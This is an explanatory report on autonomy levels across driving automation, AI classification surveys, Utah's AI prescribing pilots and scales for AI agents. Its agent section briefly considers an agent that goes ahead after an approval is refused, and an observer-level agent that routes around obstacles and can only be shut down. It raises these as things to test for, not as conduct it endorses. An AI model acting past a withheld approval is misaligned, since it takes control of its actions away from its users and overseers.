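Human-factors researchers object that level 3 encourages drivers to stop paying attention, then relies on them to take over at short notice. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take back control in non-urgent situations. The median driver took about 4.5 seconds with no other task and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds.

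The slowest drivers matter most, because a car that gives ten seconds' warning also has to work for drivers who need longer. The experiment was small, and people may hurry more when they see a crash ahead. But touching the wheel is only the start of a takeover, since the man with the email also has to work out why the officer is waving.

Makers of level 3 cars reply that they don't rely on the person alone. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot has been approved in Germany, Nevada and California for use in traffic jams at up to about 40 mph. The car monitors whether the driver is available, gives about ten seconds' warning, and stops if nobody responds. This is a good answer for slow traffic but a weaker one at 130 km/h, when a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and stopping in a live lane is dangerous.

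Google's car project, which later became Waymo, gave up on cars that sometimes needed the driver to take over and decided to build ones that never did. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had filmed test users napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph.

Level 2 has a similar and arguably worse problem, because the driver must notice the hazard without any request from the car. Tesla acknowledged part of this problem in December 2023, when it concluded in a recall filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances (summarised in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

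### Britain's legal test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if its maker designed a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

A level 2 feature fails this test because it needs a person to watch. A level 3 feature can pass only if it is safe without that person's attention. The government decides whether to authorise a vehicle, so a company can't decide this by choosing a label. The Act also requires actual capability, which SAE International's approach leaves out.

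Someone who sits in the driver's seat while such a feature is driving becomes a "user-in-charge". That person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, including speeding or running a red light, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the car issues a "transition demand", the user must take control within a set period, and the immunity ends when that period does. In the motorway example, the man would be immune at five seconds, but not if he were still writing after the period ended.

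Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine that company or suspend the authorisation. Vehicles with no user-in-charge also need a licensed operator. If a self-driving car injures someone, an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to pay first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove a software defect before they receive compensation.

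The Act also gives the government power to reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles, which would let it address names like Tesla's before any crash. Most of this has yet to take effect, and the government is aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. The British approach seems better than the SAE levels for assigning blame, although the levels remain useful to engineers. Some lawyers have proposed similar liability levels for software agents.

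### American and UN rules in late 2026

The United States has no equivalent national test. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek recalls. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California requires permits for autonomous vehicles but not for level 2 cars.

Many federal standards assume a human driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car complied with every applicable standard. NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of that certification the day service began, including how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

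The UN rules draw a clearer line between assisting a driver and replacing one. Regulation No. 171 covers level 2 assistance and requires the car to check that its driver is paying attention. Regulation No. 157 covers level 3 lane keeping, at first only up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. Countries that apply these rules approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

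The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so the binding rules would not have changed by early December even if the vote passed.

### Does remote help make Waymo less autonomous?

Waymo's robotaxis operate at level 4 within mapped areas, with nobody at the wheel. Sometimes a car can't resolve a situation and contacts a person at another location. Critics have asked whether such a car is really driving itself.

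The standard distinguishes two kinds of remote help. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time, which does not count as driving automation. A remote assistant gives information or advice while the car does all of the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras and tells the car that the object is an empty bag. Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants who respond to requests from the car but do not drive it.

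Under the standard, a level 4 car that receives remote assistance stays at level 4, as long as it can reach a safe stop without that help. If it sometimes needed a remote person to take over to stay safe, it would be level 3. But SAE International also says that systems which depend on outside parties for important functions are "cooperative rather than autonomous". So Waymo's cars can need no driver and still not be fully autonomous, in the sense of being self-sufficient.

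A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed this dependence. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but that a surge of requests to its remote staff caused delays and added to congestion. The cars could wait without a person's answer, but some couldn't start moving again promptly. The level 4 label seems right for judging the risk of a crash. A city planning for emergencies would also want to know how many cars each remote assistant supports and what happens when all of those cars need help at once.

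An assistant can't help if the car doesn't detect a problem. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

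*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order changed the conditions of Waymo's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every other market too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars are still level 4, because the level depends on what Waymo designed them to do. Their authorised autonomy is narrower, and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that it will stay that way in California until Waymo corrects the problems.

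## An experiment: can people apply autonomy labels consistently?

Carmakers assign SAE levels to their own features, but government inventories of AI systems often depend on labels from people who did not build the systems. Those labels are useful only if different people would choose the same ones. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Catherine Aiken (2021) tested whether they would, using a survey experiment at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

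CSET had been working with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Both wanted a classification scheme, and their discussions with CSET produced four frameworks.

| Framework | Labels for autonomy | What else respondents labelled |
|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact |
| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact |
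| D | High, medium, low | Impact and seven other characteristics, such as sector and type of data |

Impact means roughly how much harm a system's decisions could do, for example to people's safety or civil rights. In frameworks B and C, respondents saw a chart of autonomy against impact, where darker cells marked systems that need more oversight.

The survey ran in September and December 2020, with 361 respondents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person used one framework, read short descriptions of three to five systems and picked labels for them. Together they made 1,831 classifications. The systems included Aegis (the naval defence system whose legal category changes with its mode), a credit scorer, a program that plays the board game Go, and software that finds icebergs in satellite images.

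Aiken counted a label as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose it, and as accurate if it also matched the label experts had agreed on. She set the threshold above half to allow for sampling error. The test is still lenient, because if 65% of people choose one of three labels, two respondents picked at random will agree only about half the time.

### Impact was easier to label than autonomy

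Framework C did best of the three frameworks that had only two dimensions. Its users labeled impact consistently for five of the eight systems, but autonomy for only two. On average, they matched the experts on 73% of impact labels and 48% of autonomy labels. Someone guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time.

Agreement also varied a lot between systems. With frameworks B and C, 94% of all possible pairs of respondents agreed on the impact of Aegis. With framework A and its summary chart, only 28% of pairs agreed on the autonomy of a video scanner for search and rescue, and the same share agreed on the autonomy of a tool that grades the quality of face photographs. Framework A had four autonomy labels, so respondents choosing at random would have agreed about 25% of the time.

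The systems that respondents labeled consistently tended to be those at the top of the autonomy scale. Respondents read that Aegis detects missiles and fires interceptors at them, which leaves little to interpret. The description omitted Aegis's other modes.

Impact may be easier to label than autonomy because readers can infer it from the subject. Anything that involves missiles or people in the water sounds serious, whereas autonomy depends on what happens between a system's output and its effect on the world. The subject can also mislead readers, though. About 64% of respondents thought the face-photograph tool put fundamental rights at risk, one percentage point short of the threshold for a consistent label. But developers used the tool's scores only to judge whether an image was reliable, and Aiken suggests that news coverage of facial recognition influenced the respondents.

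The results for autonomy depend heavily on the threshold for consistency. When Aiken lowered it to a simple majority, the share of systems with consistent autonomy labels more than doubled for frameworks B and C and tripled for D. An early note on the trial of framework D, hosted by the OECD (2021), had listed autonomy among the easier dimensions. The note covered 114 classifications, and a majority had matched the expert label for all but two systems. So people often lean towards one autonomy label, but a large minority chooses another. That might be good enough for a rough survey of what a department owns, but it's a weak basis for legal duties because a company could reasonably dispute its label.

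### The drug tool that was "medium" or "low"

Caster is a tool that predicts harmful interactions between drugs. According to the description, it models chemical reactions to make its predictions, and scientists then evaluate the output. Of the people who used framework D, 76% said Caster had medium autonomy, whereas the experts said it had low autonomy.

The wording of the options probably explains the difference. CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* questionnaire describes a medium system as one that "provides predictions or recommendations for human action", and a low one as one that "identifies information for human decision-making". The respondents read that Caster predicts interactions, so they chose the option that mentioned predictions. The experts may have reasoned that a prediction is only information until a scientist has evaluated it.

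The respondents' answer seems at least as good as the experts', given the text they had. The two groups may have agreed about how Caster works and who makes the decision, and disagreed only about what to call its output. A regulator that reserved extra checks for medium systems would still have treated Caster differently depending on which group it asked. Caster was the only system whose autonomy users of framework D labelled consistently, so none of their autonomy labels was both consistent and accurate.

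### Do descriptive labels help?

Aiken reports that people labelled autonomy more consistently and accurately with "action, decision, perception" than with "high, medium, low". A likely reason is that people may compare a system with different things when deciding whether its autonomy is "high". "Action", "decision" and "perception" name the furthest step that a system completes without a person, which a reader can look for in a description.

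The credit scorer combines a set of rules with an applicant's payment history, calculates a score and recommends granting or refusing the loan. A bank employee reviews the recommendation and decides.

With framework C, a reader can first ask whether the system acts by itself. The scorer doesn't, because the employee grants the loan. The next level down is producing a prediction or recommendation that a person then acts on. The scorer does this, so it has decision autonomy.

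Framework A is harder to apply. It defines medium autonomy partly as making recommendations for a person to judge, which fits the scorer. But its definition of low autonomy includes needing a person to provide "ultimate decision-making authority", which also fits. Someone who skimmed the definitions might choose "high", because the scorer calculates every score automatically.

Framework C's labels can also mislead, because a system with "decision autonomy" leaves the loan decision to a person. People using the framework did not reach 65% agreement on either the credit scorer's autonomy or its impact.

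The evidence for descriptive labels is also weaker than Aiken's summary suggests. Besides its labels, Framework A differed from C in having longer definitions and a fourth option, and people used it in an earlier round on a partly different set of systems. Frameworks B and C are a better comparison because they define the autonomy levels in identical words and differ only in the labels. Aiken found only slight differences in how consistently people labelled autonomy, mainly between A and the other two. C's overall lead over B came mostly from impact, for which both frameworks used the same labels and definitions, so some of that lead may be due to chance. *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, the OECD's summary of the experiment, more cautiously reports "some evidence" that descriptive labels help.

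Descriptive labels still seem the better choice, mainly because people who disagree about a label can check what the system does. But shorter definitions may have helped just as much. A summary chart also helped. Half of the people who used framework A did not get the chart, and they matched the experts on only 43% of labels, significantly less often than those who did.

### Who did the labelling

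The respondents were not regulators, and only 13% reported high familiarity with AI. Respondents took an average of 11 minutes to complete the whole survey. Most apparently paid attention, since 94% of those in the second round passed an attention check. They had only a paragraph about each system, whereas an official compiling a real inventory could read the technical documents or call the developer. Aiken found that labels varied more when the description didn't specify how people used the system.

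Short descriptions probably lowered agreement on everything. They don't fully explain the gap in agreement between impact and autonomy, because the same people labelled both from the same descriptions, most of which described what a person does with the output.

The accuracy figures are less reliable because they depend on the experts' classifications. Usually three to five experts classified each system. They sometimes disagreed, and the researchers then settled on one answer without complete knowledge of the system. Aiken therefore treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency, which is sensible given Caster.

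Only 11 US government officials took part. They matched the experts on 58% of labels, compared with 52% for the online respondents. Their labels were consistent for 57% of impact classifications and 29% of autonomy classifications. Aiken left these results out of her main findings because only four to six officials labelled each system, so one person could change whether a label counted as consistent. The results point in the same direction as those from the larger sample, though.

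A later survey gives better evidence that the problem isn't limited to casual online workers. In June 2021 the OECD invited people from government, business, civil society and academia to classify seven systems with a longer version of framework D, and it received 151 complete classifications (OECD, 2022). Average consistency was 56% for autonomy, compared with 70% for risks to human rights and 85% for whether personal data were identifiable. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, was the only system that more than 65% of respondents placed at the same autonomy level. No level received more than half of the answers for the credit scorer or for an online shop's recommendation engine.

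### What the OECD kept

The OECD published its final framework in February 2022. It kept autonomy as a criterion but replaced the levels with a set that originated in aviation. With no-action autonomy, a person uses or ignores the system's output. Low-, medium- and high-action autonomy correspond to having a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

These levels depend on whose consent an action needs, so it no longer matters whether an output is a prediction or just information. Caster would presumably have no-action autonomy, since scientists can use its predictions or ignore them.

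The new definitions did not prevent confusion at the OECD itself. Its report labels the credit scorer "Low autonomy", but the launch slides, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), label credit-scoring systems "Medium (human on-the-loop)". Read literally, the slides describe a system that grants or refuses loans unless someone steps in. Banks may well use both arrangements, but the OECD doesn't explain in either document which one it means. The old adjectives may also have contributed to the confusion, because framework D gave medium autonomy to systems that only make recommendations.

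The OECD marked some criteria for use only "where objective and consistent information is available". One of them is data quality, which had the lowest consistency in the 2021 survey at 52%. Autonomy scored only slightly higher and needs the same warning, but doesn't have it. The early note on framework D also suggested asking whether people can reverse a system's decision. The final list omits this question but includes one about whether users can challenge or correct the output.

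Governments can use the framework to describe systems in public registers or as a starting point for assessing risk, but it imposes no duties of its own. Two British health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and the guidance institute NICE, were adapting it to help decide which technologies to assess.

### Few tests on AI agents

Most systems in these surveys did one job each. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how often people agree when they independently label the autonomy of the same AI agents, although researchers in clinical AI have called for agreement tests. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 measure related things.

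Most of them report a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, which Aiken's percentages do not. If two people each call 80% of systems "high" at random, they will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and values above 0.6 are generally acceptable. If the two people in this example agreed on 80% of systems, their kappa would be only about 0.38.

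Trained raters can agree very well on an autonomy scale. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers read developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI at work and placed each answer on a five-level scale, with a kappa of 0.94. However, they were rating people's preferences rather than AI systems, and an answer such as "it must ask me first" already gives the rater much of the classification.

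In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) had a language model sort agents' tools into perception, reasoning and action, categories close to those in framework C. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. When six experts judged whether tools were narrow or general in purpose, agreement was 72% and kappa was only 0.3. This fits the idea that people agree more easily about what software does than about how much of a quality it has.

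Judging when a person should step in may be harder still. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked the points in agents' runs where someone should intervene. Their agreement was 0.047 on a similar chance-corrected scale, barely above chance. One flagged 15 points and another only 6.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assigned autonomy levels to real products. It recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. Only 37 of the 1,350 entries had discrepancies, but that figure covers everything from prices to safety tests, and reviewing an existing label is easier than choosing one independently. Many of the autonomy labels are also ranges, such as levels 2 to 4 on a five-level scale for ChatGPT Agent. Wide ranges make disagreement less likely but are less informative to a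 regulator.

Raters could also disagree because they are measuring different things. Lassiter and Bent find that some existing scales for agents are based on the agent's performance, while others use the agent's role or the user's role, and that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes scoring an agent by inspecting its code, which should leave less to each rater's judgement. Raters would still need to look at the same configuration. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how it is set up, and that users can configure a coding agent such as Claude Code to carry out many steps from a single prompt.

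## AI prescribing: the same software under less and less supervision

A system can become more autonomous without any change to its settings or code if people stop checking its work before it takes effect. Utah plans to allow this in stages for software that prescribes acne treatments. On 5 October 2026, the digital health start-up Nolla Health launched a one-year pilot there for adults with mild to moderate acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

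Patients give basic health information and upload photos of their faces in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The software analyses the photos and recommends a treatment. It may prescribe only low-risk topical products, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block patients or refer them to a clinician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or if they have severe acne or a known medical reason to avoid the drug. The state calls these exclusions "hard stops".

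Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. The first period can last up to 12 months, and the office can grant up to two 12-month extensions. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out Nolla's terms and prohibits the company from implying that the state endorses its product. An earlier pilot with the company Doctronic began around the start of 2026 and covers only prescription renewals.

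### What changes at patient 101

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that physicians will review the software's recommendations for the first 100 patients before any prescription reaches a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, they will review prescriptions that have already been sent, and the checks will become lighter after that.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter stages in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription. In the second, physicians review past decisions weekly. In the third, they audit at least 10% of cases each month.

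If Nolla advances on Fadul's schedule, the same software will be semi-autonomous for patient 100 and autonomous for patient 101. Patient 100 uploads her photos, the software recommends tretinoin, and two physicians must approve the prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Patient 101 has similar skin and gets the same recommendation, but his prescription goes straight to the pharmacy. A physician may look at it a week later, when the patient has already been using the cream for several days.

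The state's terms don't guarantee that the second stage will begin at patient 101. Nolla has to apply to enter it, and must first show at least 95% agreement between the software and the physicians, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". A hundred patients would produce hundreds of cases only if each patient generated several, so patient 101 may well still need two physicians' approval. Supervision changes at the second stage whenever that begins, and the company can enter that stage without altering the software.

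The software may change anyway, since Doctronic promises regular updates and "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols" in its proposal to the state. A company could therefore earn lighter supervision with one version and keep it for a different one. Federal rules on medical devices address this problem separately.

### What the evidence has to show

Nolla's criteria are at least specific. But if physicians agreed with exactly 95% of the next 500 prescriptions, they would object to about 25, after the patients had already received them.

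The rule about hard stops is weaker than it sounds, because only some cases test it. If one case in ten involves a hard stop, 300 cases include 30, and software that missed one hard stop in twenty would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting through all 30 without a miss. The company could get much better evidence by testing the software on many cases that all involve a hard stop. Fadul says Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and many of those may have involved hard stops.

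Doctronic's original terms were looser. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, requires physicians to review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients, every decision after the fact for the next 1,000 patients, and 5–10% of renewals each month after that. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

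The count of 250 also covered the whole list of nearly 200 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Each advance still needs the office's approval.

### A scale for clinical tasks

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, Journal of Medical Internet Research, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale that fits these pilots well. A system's level depends mainly on whether it can carry out an action and whether a person authorises each case. The last column below applies the scale to Utah.

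| Level | What the system might do for a patient with acne | Utah stages |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Show the doctor a treatment guideline | None |
| A1: advisory decision support | Suggest tretinoin and leave the doctor to write the prescription | None |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare the prescription, which a doctor must authorise | Nolla stage 1, Doctronic phase 1 |
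| A3: bounded delegated action | Send the prescription itself, within set limits | Nolla stages 2 and 3, Doctronic phases 2 and 3 |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Run the treatment over time and adjust it | None |

Liu and Liu emphasise two boundaries. The first, between A1 and A2, is where a system starts preparing orders that are ready to carry out. This matters even though a doctor still decides, because the doctor only has to accept a finished prescription instead of choosing the drug and dose. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

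The second is the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone approving each case at the time. Nolla's software will cross this boundary when it enters its second stage. It will cross no boundary when it moves to the third, although physicians will go from reviewing every prescription to reviewing perhaps one in ten. A regulator who recorded only "A3" would miss that change. Liu and Liu propose separately recording what a system may do and under what conditions, and documenting the argument that the evidence justifies that much authority.

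A pharmacist still handles each prescription after the delegation boundary. In Doctronic's pilot, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. This check is useful, but it doesn't return the software to A2, because the order has already gone out and nobody had to approve the decision to prescribe.

The scale classifies a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can be at several levels at once. In the first stage, Nolla's software prescribes at A2. But it can also turn away a patient who triggers a hard stop, and the two-physician rule covers only prescriptions, so refusing a patient appears to be an A3 action from the first day. The software also follows patients through weekly check-ins. Fadul says patients who aren't getting the results they want move up to a clinician, so the software apparently doesn't adjust their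 treatment alone, and the check-ins probably don't qualify as A4.

### Do the physicians really check?

At A2, supervision is only as good as the review. A physician with a long queue of mostly good prescriptions may start approving them out of habit, and so may a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands all day.

The best evidence from Utah comes from Doctronic's first five months, when physicians reviewed every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said doctors were still in the loop while "the AI is still doing all the work".

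These physicians disagreed with about one recommended renewal in eleven. If the second phase had already begun, about 65 renewals for every 1,000 requests would have gone to a pharmacy against a physician's judgement. Slides from the State of Utah describe the disagreements as generally mild in risk and the software as overcautious. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

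An agreement rate also doesn't show how many bad recommendations the physicians accepted. It may even reward careless review, because a physician who approves everything produces 100% agreement, and high agreement allows a company to reduce supervision. According to the same slides, clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate was also about 91%, a 95% threshold would require more agreement with the software than doctors reach among themselves. A company could meet the threshold with better software, easier cases or more deferential reviewers, and the agreement rate wouldn't show which was responsible.

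Nolla's second physician should help, but only if the two physicians judge separately. If each would miss one bad prescription in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in twenty-five. If both tend to trust the software's answer, that share rises towards one in five. A second physician also adds little when the information is wrong. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, neither the software nor a reviewer reading the same form is likely to find out.

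A better test would be to mix deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the physicians reject. Doctronic's benchmarks don't include such a test. The state plans for outside auditors to examine decision logs and stress-test the software's guardrails, but this would test the software more than the people reviewing it.

### Who answers for an unreviewed prescription

Every prescription in the pilots carries the name of a licensed physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quoted State Senator Kirk Cullimore as saying that the Doctronic pilot reinforces the principle of "doctor, not device". After the delegation boundary, though, the named physician may have approved only a protocol for the software to follow. Approving a protocol in advance doesn't make the prescribing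 semi-autonomous, just as choosing a weapon's search area before launch doesn't make the weapon semi-autonomous.

The state's AI office says that these physicians carry responsibility and that their licensing standards are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient.

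Patients can still sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, and Nolla may not disclaim liability in its terms of service. Companies must report a critical failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing all prescriptions in advance. In Liu and Liu's terms, the software drops from A3 to A2, again without being changed.

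### Physicians' objections and the state's reasons

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, and that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". On 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended in a letter that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

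Critics of the Doctronic pilot argue that renewing a prescription is more than routine paperwork. The advocacy group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, whether laboratory tests are overdue, or whether a new medicine interacts with the old one. The questions in Doctronic's software cover all three, but the software relies partly on patients' answers. In May the state considered requiring access to patients' existing health records, the subject of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The state's slides list improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

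Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thinks the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". But she criticised the lack of performance data, the absence of any planned independent evaluation, and terms of service that disclaimed liability (Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The state has since started an outside evaluation and had the liability terms clarified. Her other concern, which is harder to fix, is that a patient who no longer sees a doctor for renewals loses a chance to receive preventive care.

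The state's case is that the alternative can be poor. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, cites a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. If so, the software should be compared with hurried renewals and lapsed prescriptions, and its long list of questions may be an improvement on both. Fadul similarly argues that if software handled acne, dermatologists could spend the time on melanoma.

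These reasons justify trying the software, but they don't determine when advance review should end. As a general rule, the state is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. By that rule, Nolla's pilot is easier to defend than Doctronic's, even though its software diagnoses patients and starts new treatments. The wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation or do nothing, and the patient can stop using it.

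Doctronic's original list included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the state has since removed, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Wrongly renewing or refusing a blood thinner can lead to serious bleeding or a stroke. Yet the threshold for ending advance review is 250 prescriptions for every group of drugs, whether blood thinners or hay fever tablets.

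## AI agents: scales built on the user's role

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It repeats this until it finishes, gives up or asks for help. A user can often reduce supervision of an agent with one setting, whereas a patient in Utah cannot change how closely physicians check the prescribing software.

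Developers define "agent" differently. Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI uses the term for systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic uses it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. An assistant that plans its own searches but needs permission for each one fits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's. Lassiter and Bent also describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

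*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what remains for the user to do. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from both capability and "agency", which depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but is highly autonomous if it processes figures all day with nobody watching.

### One request at five levels

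Feng and colleagues use the same agent to illustrate all five of their levels, changing only the user's role from one level to the next. The agent can operate ordinary computer programs, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it to help her understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still stop |
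|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Every action, because the agent waits for her to ask or approve |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while she analyses the data | Any step, by editing the plan or taking over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics to pursue | Any step, by pausing the agent and requesting changes |
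| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but asks for passwords and for approval of certain actions | The actions that need her approval |
| 5 | Observer | Writes the whole report alone and keeps a log | Only the entire run, with an emergency off-switch |

At level 2 the user can rewrite the agent's paragraphs herself. At level 3 she may have to message the agent to request the change, though the agent still consults her and might ask what she needs from the report. A level 4 agent chooses a format itself, such as a casual document with bullet points, and asks her only to confirm it.

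The levels also differ in how the agent responds when it can't open an article. At level 2 it tells the user, who decides whether to get access or skip the article. At level 4 it asks for a password if there is a login screen, and otherwise ignores articles it can't reach. At level 5 it keeps trying other approaches or changes its plan to avoid the obstacle. If the user of a level 5 agent sees in the log that it has chosen an unreliable dataset, she can't tell it to pick another one and can only shut it down.

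Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for tasks with many small decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Exceptions might include closed test environments, and material so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse.

### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government agency, a nonprofit organisation or a company could issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run its own tests before granting the certificate. Other developers and other agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

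Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. If the research agent gained a tool for editing databases, its developer would have to renew the certificate, although minor changes might get a quicker review. Certificates could be hard to keep valid for products that let users connect new tools themselves, because a user might connect one on the day they install the agent.

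Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it is level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. Otherwise, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. Its level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

This procedure partly measures capability, which the scale was meant to leave out. A weak agent that never asks for help could end up at level 2 because it needed so many corrections to pass. Since a certificate sets a ceiling, its issuer mostly needs to know whether the agent stays within it. A more direct test would be to refuse an approval and see whether the agent goes ahead anyway. As of December 2026, no government appears to require such certificates.

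### The same agent on three other scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general. Its scale ranks agents from A.0 to A.5 by how much of the work they do without oversight. At A.2, an agent automates a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything itself in certain circumstances.

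Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at A.3 when it has tools, and a Waymo car at A.4. The research agent closely resembles Claude with tools, so A.3 seems right for it. AlphaGo, which can only play Go, is also at A.3, so a regulator who used only the autonomy score would treat it and a web agent alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish AlphaGo from Claude with other scores, including one for "efficacy", or how much a system can affect its surroundings.

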